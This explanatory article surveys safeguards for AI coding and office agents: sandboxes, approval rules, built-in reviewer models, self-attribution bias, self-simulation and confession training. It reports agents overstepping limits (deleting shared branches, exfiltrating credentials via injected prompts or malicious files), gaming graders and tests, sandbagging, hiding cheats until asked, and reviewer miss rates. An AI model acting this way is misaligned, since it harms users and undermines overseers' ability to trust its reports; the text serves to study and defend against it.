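# Self-audit and external review as safeguards for AI agents that plan and carry out tasks

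## How an agent turns a goal into actions, and who can check it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can plan steps, act, read the results and continue towards a goal. A person states the goal in ordinary language, and the agent edits files, runs commands or sends data until it reports that the task is done. Because these actions have effects outside the conversation, someone or something has to judge whether they are safe, whether the user authorised them and whether the agent's account of them is true. In a self-audit, the model that planned or took an action also judges it. In an external review, people or organisations independent of the agent's builders and operators examine the agent or its records. Many checks fall between the two.

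### The loop and its checkpoints

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a typical case. A program on the user's machine assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the sandbox (the restricted environment in which commands run) and the user's request. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. The program runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a message without a tool request, which can take hundreds of calls. Codex can send its queries to any service with a compatible interface, so users can also supply their own access to a model.

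The model only produces text, and the surrounding software carries out the actions requested in that text. A check can stop a requested action before the software executes it.

A user might ask an agent to "clean up the old branches in this repository". A repository holds a project's files and their history, and a branch is a parallel line of work within it. Branches exist both on the user's own machine and on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The request doesn't specify which copy the user means or what counts as old. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the company's own coding agent, describes a case where such a request went wrong. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match some of them and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the local ones. A run like this has the following stages; the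 number of branches is invented.

| Stage | What happens | Check that can sit here |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user types the request | The agent asks what "old" means and whether shared branches count |
| Plan | The model writes: list branches, select the stale ones, delete them, report | The user or a reviewing model accepts or rejects the plan |
| Tool call that reads | The agent lists all branches, and the list joins the prompt | Little to approve, since nothing changes; a scanner can search the output for instructions that an attacker planted |
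| Tool call that deletes | The model requests the deletion of 14 branches on the server | A person, a fixed rule or a reviewing model allows or blocks the command |
| Sandbox limit | The command needs the network, which the sandbox closes | The sandbox refuses, or the agent asks to go outside it |
| Final report | The model writes that it removed 14 old branches | Someone compares the report with the transcript and with the server |

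People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents and 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, so the figures do not measure how many bad plans users catch. Also, a user who accepts "delete stale branches" thinking it refers to the local copy has not approved a later command that deletes branches on the server.

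When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter representation of what has happened so far. The model's final report on a long run may therefore rely on a condensed version of its early actions. Anyone who wants to verify the report needs the original tool calls. OpenAI keeps logs of its agents' activity so it can audit that activity later.

### What a sandbox enforces

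A sandbox limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes this technical boundary from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Codex starts with network access off, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes, and commands such as git (the usual program for managing branches) inherit the sandbox's limits. The deletion on the server then fails or triggers a request for permission. This happens whether the model misread the user, followed an attacker or understood the task perfectly, because the limit doesn't depend on judging intent. Limits can also be finer than on or off. Dworken and Weller-Davies describe a proxy for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that checks branch names and repository destinations before a git command goes through.

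An exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026 showed that no reviewer can offer the same guarantee as a block on outgoing traffic. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's wishes had no grounds to object, because the user had entered the instruction. A block on outgoing traffic would still have stopped the transfer.

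Within its limits, though, a sandbox does not separate good actions from bad ones. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could reach Anthropic's servers because the product needs them. An outsider showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to those servers under the attacker's account. The sandbox let the data out because the destination was on its approved list. Similarly, in the branch example, network access that lets the agent publish code may also let it delete branches, unless something inspects the traffic more closely.

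A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. Codex's sandbox applies to its built-in shell tool, but tools the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. Isolation can also prevent other safeguards from monitoring the agent. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine, and Anthropic could offer them event logs to collect afterwards but no live view.

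A rule that matches the wording of commands is a weaker safeguard than a sandbox. Claude Code users can require approval for every command that begins with "git push", including the usual command for deleting a branch on a server. Anthropic warns in its settings guide that the rule does not match if an option comes between "git" and "push".

### When a check takes place

A check before an action can prevent harm. It has to rely on the request and the history so far, and it must be fast if the agent makes hundreds of calls. Deleting shared branches is a good candidate for such a check. The default rules for Claude Code's reviewer list it among destructive git actions, according to extracts that the programmer Simon Willison published.

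After a run, a reviewer has time to read the whole transcript and inspect what changed, but it is too late to stop anything. Such a review can find faults that a successful result conceals. For example, if the only test is whether the old branches are gone, an agent passes even if it never checked them for unmerged work. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (2025) worked with MontyCloud, a company that automates cloud management, and saw agents complete their tasks while departing from policy in ways that existing assessments missed. They proposed comparing each run with a specification, monitoring it as it happens, and having a model judge the logs.

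Records have limits too. Anthropic observes that when planted text in a tool's output steers an agent into sending data away, the log shows a successful, authorised call. Someone who later reviews only the calls has little evidence that the agent was manipulated.

Tests before release use prepared cases, so they can cover situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) contrasts them with audits after deployment, which examine a system's real behaviour following an incident, at intervals or continuously. Outsiders can take part before release only if the company invites them or the law requires it. Prepared tests also cannot contain the particular repository, colleagues and half-finished work that an agent will meet in use, so a good test result does not replace the later audits.

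### Three ways to be independent

Software engineers considered reviewer independence long before AI agents existed. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, on the independent verification and validation of software, cites a definition by the engineering body IEEE that divides independence into technical, managerial and financial independence. The National Academies describe the common idea as a review team's freedom to work without interference or restraint. A slightly different division is useful for AI agents, because a model can review a copy of itself. The reviewer can have a different context from the agent, be a different model or belong to a different organisation.

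After forty steps, an agent's prompt contains its own earlier arguments that certain branches are abandoned. A reviewer with a different context, such as a new instance of the same model given only the user's request and the delete command, starts without those arguments. Anthropic removed both the agent's prose and the tool results from what its built-in reviewer reads, so that the agent could not persuade it to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, putting them back made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. But without them, if the user never named a branch, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

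A reviewer that runs on a different model may lack the blind spots that the agent's training produced, while a fresh copy of the same model probably shares them. Even two different models can make the same mistake if they rely on the same instructions. Claude Code's reviewer reads the same project instructions file as the agent, so a careless line in it, such as "branches older than a month are disposable", would influence both.

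A different organisation has less reason to want a favourable answer. Diakopoulos notes that conflicts of interest can damage the quality of an audit, and that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better word than "audit" when a product team examines its own system. However, outsiders have less access to the system. At a minimum, they must be able to give it inputs and observe its outputs; for some questions they need the model's parameters, its source code or details of its training. If the company under review chooses the reviewer, pays them and selects the records, the reviewer has little of the managerial and financial independence in the IEEE definition.

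Self-audit has none of these separations. In fresh-context review, a new instance judges the run, so the context changes but perhaps nothing else does. Built-in reviewers such as Codex Auto-review and Claude Code auto mode have a different context, sometimes a different model, and a narrower task than the agent, but they come from the same maker. OpenAI gives the approval decision to a separate agent because, it argues, an agent under pressure to finish its work may treat an approval step as one more obstacle.

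External review is done by a different organisation, normally with different context, but it may still use the same model. If an investigator has the agent's own model read thousands of transcripts, the review may miss the same problems the agent did. A more independent check also isn't better in every respect, since the built-in reviewer sees a delete command before it runs, while an outside investigator may arrive weeks later.

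### Misses and false alarms

Whoever does the reviewing can make two kinds of mistake. The miss rate is the share of truly bad actions that a reviewer lets through; one minus the miss rate is its recall. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it wrongly blocks or flags. Anthropic's first published test of its built-in reviewer gives roughly these counts, worked back from the percentages:

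| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 43 | 9 | 52 |
| Acceptable actions | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 9 out of 52, or 17%, and the false alarm rate is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%. The miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 bad actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The two rows come from separate collections. The bad actions come from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, and the acceptable ones come from ordinary work. The sizes of the two collections therefore can't be used to estimate how common bad actions are.

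The share of alarms that are justified depends on that frequency. If one action in a thousand were bad, 10,000 actions would include ten bad ones. The reviewer would block about eight of those, along with 40 harmless actions, so only one block in six would be justified. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad action gets through. An agent that tried three different bad actions would get at least one past this reviewer 43% of the time, if the misses were independent.

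A reviewer that raises fewer false alarms tends to miss more bad actions. In Anthropic's reviewer, a fast first filter missed 6.6% of bad actions and blocked 8.5% of acceptable ones, or 850 in every 10,000. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

People also miss dangerous commands. In a later study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and 143 of them refused it, a miss rate of 86%. The built-in reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, a miss rate of 11%. These rates don't count safe commands blocked by mistake, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

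### Self-criticism in 2023

Self-criticism dates back to the first popular agents. AutoGPT, an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) describes how such agents generated "Thoughts", "Reasoning", "Plan" and "Criticism" for each action. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the instructions, which required the model to write its criticism and its next command in a single reply, with no separate check between them. The poster was not convinced that the criticism was needed. Chen, in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, found that the program could also review a proposed action through a second model call, and that it paused for the user after each loop. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among an actor, an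 evaluator that scored each attempt and a model that turned the score into written advice for the next one. The agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text simulation, but it used a hand-written rule to detect when it was stuck, and on factual questions the evaluator compared its answers with the correct ones. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested self-correction without such help. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, it rose to 97.5%. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

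Later results are better where the rules are explicit. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro plan moves in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. The same model then checked whether each move was legal, using a separate prompt that contained the problem, the rules and the plan. It tried again until it judged a plan correct or ran out of attempts. Accuracy on problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, but the method brought no gain on Blocksworld with Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model. Because the separate prompt contained only the problem, the rules and the plan, the procedure is closer to fresh-context review by the same model than to an agent judging its own work in the middle of a run. Blocksworld also defines exactly which moves are legal, while no comparable rule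 determines whether "the old branches" include the ones on the server.

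## Experiments in which a model judges its own plan or action

In the Blocksworld experiments, the model checked its plan in a separate prompt. Many agent systems instead ask the model about an action in the same conversation where it took the action. For example, a coding agent writes a patch (a proposed change to a program), and the next message asks whether the patch is safe to merge. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether the place of the question changes the answer. They found that models tended to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implied that they had taken it themselves, an effect the researchers call self-attribution bias.

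### Three places to put the same action

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, and markers in the text show whether each turn belongs to the user or to the model. Khullar and colleagues moved actions between these turns. Applied to the delete command from the branch example, their three formats would look like this:

| Format | The request | Where the command stands |
|---|---|---|
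| Same turn | Write the command and rate its risk in one reply | In the reply the model is still writing |
| Previous turn | Write the command; then, in a new message, rate its risk | In the model's own earlier turn |
| New context | Rate the risk of this command, pasted into a new conversation | In the user's turn |

The new context served as the baseline. Its prompt normally presented the action as a proposal without naming an author.

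The researchers also varied the actual source of the action. In an on-policy test, the model rates something it generated, while in an off-policy test it rates text from another source, even if the researchers pasted that text into the model's own turn.

Most of the main experiments concerned code. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, and the projects' own tests determined whether a patch worked. The researchers picked bugs that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be plausible. To study security, they planted code comments that looked like a maintainer's notes and contained instructions to do something unsafe, such as write a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, and asked models to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch.

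Outside coding, the experiments used 200 written scenarios about emails, pop-ups and system notifications, half of them involving phishing or scams, and a simulated office in which an assistant under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents. The simpler tests were multiple-choice questions and ethical dilemmas. The paper counts ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although its methods section lists eleven. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025.

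### How far the ratings moved

The researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well ratings separate working patches from broken ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 was asked for the rating in the next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote the patch and the rating in one reply.

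GPT-5 inflated its ratings of broken patches more than its ratings of working ones, so the two groups overlapped more, and a stricter pass mark would not fully correct for the inflation. If GPT-5 had added two points to every patch's rating, a developer could have corrected for it by raising the pass mark by two points.

In one of the security settings, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented a planted instruction. The swings were more extreme in the simulated office, where Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context and at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. For the computer-use scenarios, the researchers excluded cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken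 the harmful action or substituted a safer one. The model may well have been most critical in those cases, so the reported shifts could overstate the average.

Giving Claude Sonnet 4 larger budgets for hidden reasoning when it rated insecure code did not consistently reduce the bias.

Not every model showed the bias in every setting. On open-ended ethical questions, ten models rated the harmfulness of text they had not written. Seven were harsher on average when the text appeared to be their own. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.4 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.7.

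Only the code-correctness tests had an independent measure of each action's quality. A reader of the researchers' post about the study, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, noticed that in these tests almost all the other models seemed to score GPT-5's patches below those of GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model. The reader wondered whether the judges' scores were very informative. The AUROC of 0.99 suggests that they were for GPT-5's patches, but it doesn't show that judges can compare the work of different models.

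### The same model in a new context

GPT-5 distinguished its own working patches from its broken ones almost perfectly when it saw them in a new conversation. The experiment is therefore evidence against asking an agent about its action in the conversation where it acted, but not against every use of the same model as a reviewer. Khullar and colleagues describe moving the transcript and the action into a new context as a relatively easy fix. Developers have a reason to avoid it, because a new context has to process the material again, while a follow-up question lets the software reuse computation already stored for the conversation. A model's action and judgement also differed in an incident at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project although the same model, asked separately, often called such an attack harmful.

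A new context doesn't by itself make a model a good reviewer, though. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Even in a new session, the model found only 27% of them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that are reported. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a repeated review in the original session 21.7%. The new session's advantage was statistically significant only over the repeated review. The first version of the paper had also reported a clear advantage over a single review, but Song later excluded one run after finding that most of the text in its results appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files.

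These results conflict less with the GPT-5 figures than they seem to. Song planted the errors after the model had written the text, so the model was not judging its own mistakes, and Khullar and colleagues found the bias weakest for material from elsewhere. The new session also changed two things at once, because the fresh reviewer did not see the original request, only the finished text, as Song points out in a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). That may be acceptable for finding a wrong number in a tutorial, but a reviewer of the branch deletion needs the request to judge whether the user authorised it.

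### Why position matters more than a label

Khullar and colleagues also kept the insecure patches in the user's turn and changed only the stated author, attributing each patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Each model's average scores typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The large drop in perceived risk came when the model had actually written the patch and the patch appeared in the model's own turn.

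Other researchers, however, have found that labels matter. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model picked story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed list, and all ten then rated the selections. The list supplied the wording, so judges could not identify a model by its writing style. Labeling a selection "your own" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made it. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own.

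As a fraction of the scale, this shift is about as large as the half-point differences between labels in the patch experiment. A selection of story elements has no correct rating, so a label can influence the judge more than it can with a patch that contains a known security hole. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points out of ten and slightly lowered the score for feasibility. Labels may also affect some recent models less. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, telling that model that Claude had written a transcript moved its rating by less than 0.2 points out of ten.

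Nobody has yet established why a position should do more than a plain statement. A related failure, the self-correction blind spot, offers a clue. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, took an error, such as the statement that one plus one is three, and placed it either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The model then continued the conversation. Tsui defined the blind spot as

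blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when an error is in the user's turn, but 21% of the time when the same error is in its own turn, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. These models could recognise many of the errors but did not correct them when the errors were in their own turn.

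Tsui then compared the internal activations of two small models when the same error appeared in each of the two positions. The average difference was similar across sets of problems, and subtracting it while a model processed an error in its own turn generally made the model correct more errors. The role a conversation assigns to text can therefore affect how these models handle it, even when the content is the same.

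Tsui attributes the blind spot to training on example answers, which rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, and training one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced it by 76%.

A sentence such as "you wrote this" adds text to the user's turn but leaves the turn markers unchanged, which may be why it has so little effect on ratings. But whose turn the text appears in can't fully explain self-attribution bias. Tsui planted the errors. Khullar and colleagues found that planted text often produced little or no bias in their coding tests, even in the model's own turn. They conclude that the judging model must recognise its own answer in some way.

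Tsui tested whether a model corrects an error without being asked, whereas models in the rating experiments were explicitly asked for a judgement. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, but a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias in the rating experiments.

Tsui's average also overstates how much a new context could help in practice. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected natural errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, and moving the text to another turn does not supply that knowledge.

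### Why tests on fixed examples can mislead

A developer may test how well an agent judges its own actions on a stored collection of examples, because the same examples work for every model. Such a test is off-policy and can miss a model's bias toward its own actions. Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches as though it had written them itself, and the AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and the previous-turn format. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in those formats, it reached only 0.89 and 0.92. These numbers come from two different judges, but the wider comparison among models supports the same conclusion, because ratings rose most when the judge and the author were the same model.

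The difference matters when the developer sets a pass mark. Suppose no broken patch in the stored collection scores above 5, so the developer passes everything rated 6 or higher. If the agent rates its own broken patches two points too high, those that should have scored 4 or 5 will pass, even though the test results suggested a miss rate near zero.

Fixed examples sometimes reveal the bias. The 200 computer-use scenarios were all off-policy, yet models still lowered their risk ratings when the action appeared to be their own. In an earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models that the researchers had forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. However, a fixed test that finds no bias does not show that an agent judges its live actions well.

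The experiments don't show how large the bias is in ordinary agent work. Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and did not test runs with many turns or runs where the software had condensed the early history. Another reader of *Self-Attribution Bias* asked how much of the effect came from the steps that led to the action, and how much from having the action itself in the conversation. Long runs have far more of these steps. The question is also relevant to confession training, which teaches a model to report its own violations in a follow-up turn.

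### Preferring one's own work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output over those of other authors, even when no label shows who wrote what. It differs from self-attribution bias, which concerns the same action in two positions. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4 and two weaker models scored summaries of articles. All three preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. GPT-4 was much better than the other two at recognising its own work.

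A model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better, or because the question is too hard for it to judge. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and compared the results with judgements in which the judge's own answer was not among the options. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, the bias disappeared or reversed.

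Chae and colleagues found something similar when they removed the labels from their story selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above those of other models, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that scored everything nearly the same, no self-preference remained in the average score.

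Self-preference bias persists in some kinds of task. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied judges that grade answers against explicit criteria. On coding problems, the bias persisted even among the texts that the judge found most predictable, so familiarity alone did not explain it. The bias was stronger when the judge recognised the output as its own.

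An agent choosing between its own patch and another agent's could go wrong in this way. Self-preference doesn't explain the fall in GPT-5's AUROC, however, because in a new context the models in that study judged their own patches hardly more leniently than other models' patches.

### Imagining the result before acting

An agent can also check a plan before it acts by predicting the result of each possible action and choosing among the predictions. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested what such self-simulation adds in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has to find household objects and, for instance, clean them or put them somewhere. For each candidate action, the model writes a short note predicting the game's response. The same model then reads the action with its note and rates it from 1 to 9, and the agent takes the highest-rated action.

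Earlier studies had compared agents with and without such predictions. Chen and Chen instead varied the content of the notes, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. They collected 1,590 decisions with four candidate actions each, one of them impossible in the current situation. A planning program that knew where every object was determined the best action. The models chose it this often:

| Note attached to each action | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
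|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral filler text | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Its prediction for a different action | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The game's actual response | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

Actual responses helped the models and misplaced predictions hurt them, so the models did use the notes, but their own predictions worked no better than filler. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. In one game, it had just seen the CD it needed at a garbage can. Its note for the action of going to that same garbage can described seeing the CD there, and its rating of this useless move rose from 6.82 to 7.47, overtaking the correct action of picking up the CD. The two larger models predicted success for only about a quarter of impossible actions, but they recognised failure most often for actions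 they already rated last. Llama, the weakest model, benefited more from outside information. It chose the best action 72.6% of the time when it read Qwen's predictions, 5 percentage points more than with no notes and about 6 more than with its own predictions.

Self-simulation did help over whole games. Qwen completed 81.3% of 134 games when it rated actions without notes and 90.3% when the notes contained its own predictions, about as many as when they contained the game's actual responses (88.8%). Yet when it followed a prediction that an object would be in a certain place, the object was there only 32% of the time. Notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place raised the success rate to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that the notes work mainly as reminders, putting what the model knows or believes next to the action it concerns. With the notes, Qwen returned less often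 to places it had already searched.

Gemma's success rate was 77.6% when it took its first choice without rating alternatives. It fell to 70.9% when Gemma rated alternatives without predictions and rose to 76.9% when predictions were added, so self-simulation only made up for most of the drop caused by the rating step.

The experiments used ALFWorld, a simple environment, and measured how efficiently an agent reaches its goal. They did not test safety or authorisation. The distinction between a reminder and new information still applies to the agent that pauses before it deletes branches. Imagining the result might remind the agent that the user said, twenty steps earlier, that one of the branches is still in use. But the agent has to inspect the server to find out whether colleagues have unmerged work on the others.

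## Agents that report their own violations

An agent is better placed to report on a finished run than to predict the result of its next action. A prediction rests only on the agent's beliefs, but after a run its context contains every command and result, unless the software has condensed the early steps. The agent may also have access to its reasons for choosing a command, which a reviewer has to infer from the transcript. Asking for its report takes one more message and doesn't require a second model to read a long record.

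The drawback is that the agent answers in the same conversation in which it acted, where self-attribution bias can make it too lenient about its own actions. In December 2025, OpenAI published a training method meant to make these self-reports honest.

### How confession training works

A confession, as OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes it, is a second output that the model writes after its main answer. A system message, which comes from the software and not from the user, requests it. The model lists everything the answer should have achieved, including requirements that nobody spelled out, and assesses whether the answer met each one. It also lists the uncertainties and judgement calls it faced. After the branch deletion, an honest confession might look like this:

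| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Delete the old branches; delete nothing that anyone still needs |
| Compliance | The first objective is met. The second may not be, because the agent never checked the 14 branches for unmerged work |
| Uncertainties | The user did not define "old" or mention the shared server |

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to trick the grader. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the word counts.

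OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which shifts a model towards outputs that earn high scores, to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess its violations. The score for the main answer combines correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. A separate grading model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the answer's score. If an admission lowered the answer's score, training would teach the model to hide its violations. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), who worked on it at OpenAI, compare the method to an anonymous tip line where offenders can collect a reward for reporting themselves and still keep what they gained from the offence.

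The grader has no label showing whether the answer broke a rule. If OpenAI had reliable labels, it could penalise the violations directly. The grader instead rewards the model for supporting its account with evidence, so OpenAI could use the method on ordinary training tasks as well as on specially built traps.

OpenAI tested the trained model on datasets that differed from its training data and were designed to provoke scheming, cheating, broken instructions and invented facts. Averaged over these tests, the model broke a rule and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess depends on how often it broke the rules. On a single test with the same 4.4% figure, the model would have failed to confess one violation in ten if it broke the rules in 44% of cases, but 44% of its violations if it broke them in 10% of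 cases.

### When honesty earns the higher score

A model that has learned to fool the grader of its answers might also learn to fool the grader of its confessions. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually has less reason to. They imagine a programming task so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training then favours the trick. In the confession, the model can deny the trick or admit it. Even if a denial fools the grader half the time, admitting the trick earns more as long as

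P(grader accepts a true admission) > P(grader accepts a false denial).

An admission is easy to write and verify because the model can point to the line of code that contains the trick. Even an unreliable grader can therefore reward honesty.

OpenAI tried this with the word-count task, using the same weak model to grade both the letters and the confessions. During training, the model learned to trick the grader with its annotations, and the grader became worse at recognising letters that broke the rule. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

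A wrong word count is easy to point out, so the experiment is a favourable case for the theory. After a long agent run, the grader can reject the statement "I broke no rules" only by finding a violation itself, which is as hard as reviewing the run without a confession. If the model can predict which violations the grader will overlook, a false denial may score as well as an admission, which would remove the incentive to be honest. The model could also admit a minor violation and leave out a serious one.

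In OpenAI's tests, however, almost all missed violations came from confusion rather than deliberate lying. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its own mistake. Rewarding honesty cannot correct these reports, because they are not lies. For example, an agent that misreads "the old branches" as the ones on the server will report that it followed the request. The list of uncertainties may still help, but only if the agent detected that the request had two readings.

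In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. Those instructions are still in the conversation when the agent writes its confession, so they could influence the confession as well as the action.

### Later results on confessions

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved round of training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because even before training it rarely confessed to something it had not done. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective and less likely to say that it was unsure.

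The results seemed to get worse on a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. When the researchers read the apparent misses, they found that most were borderline cases, in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the threshold. These confessions left out the motive, and learning the motive is one of the main reasons to ask the agent.

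Barak and colleagues hope that a confessing model can draw on its internal computation from the original run, including reasoning it never wrote down. They don't yet know how much this helps. They would like to compare a model's confessions about its own runs with its reports on another model's runs. The results could be hard to interpret, because a model judging its own run may have better access to what happened but a stronger bias towards excusing it.

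A model's chain of thought can also provide information about its motives. A monitoring model often did worse when the researchers gave it the confession instead of the chain of thought. However, many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, while confession training targets violations. Confessions also worked when the model had produced no chain of thought, which would matter if future models reason in forms that people can't read. The researchers identify the fixed format of confessions as their weakness. A model may answer every question on the form honestly and still leave out a problem that the form doesn't cover.

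Confession training changes the same parameters the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an alternative that trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to produce honest reports. The adapter is off during the main task and on for the report, so training it cannot change how the model does the task.

Admissions can also be wrong. In *Did you lie?* (2026), models answered 40 questions on each of four traits, including inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, confessed to each trait in 7 or 8 of the 40 answers, although nobody had trained it to show any of them. Two newer Qwen models did so at most once per trait. Ordinary models do sometimes invent citations, so some of these confessions may be partly true. The results don't show how often a model trained to confess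 would accuse itself wrongly, but a developer who punished an agent for every admission would sometimes punish it for violations it hadn't committed.

### Disclosure with and without a question

Models can disclose violations without confession training when asked. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so a program could pass only by cheating. The models passed 55 times, always by fitting the program to the faulty test, for example by adding a branch for one input.

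Each run ended as soon as the tests passed. By then, Sonnet had not mentioned the special case in any of its 47 cheating runs, nor had Opus in any of its 5, while Haiku had mentioned it in 2 of 3. Ghosh then asked each model, in the same conversation, for a final report on what it had changed, why, and what else the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the cheat, although the request did not mention cheating.

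Sonnet and Opus had mostly written no visible text before the question, so they had not actively concealed their cheating. But a user who saw only the passing tests would not have known about it. The cheats were also simple and easy to see in a short program, so the perfect result may not hold for violations that are harder to describe or easier to hide.

### Completion messages and hidden tests

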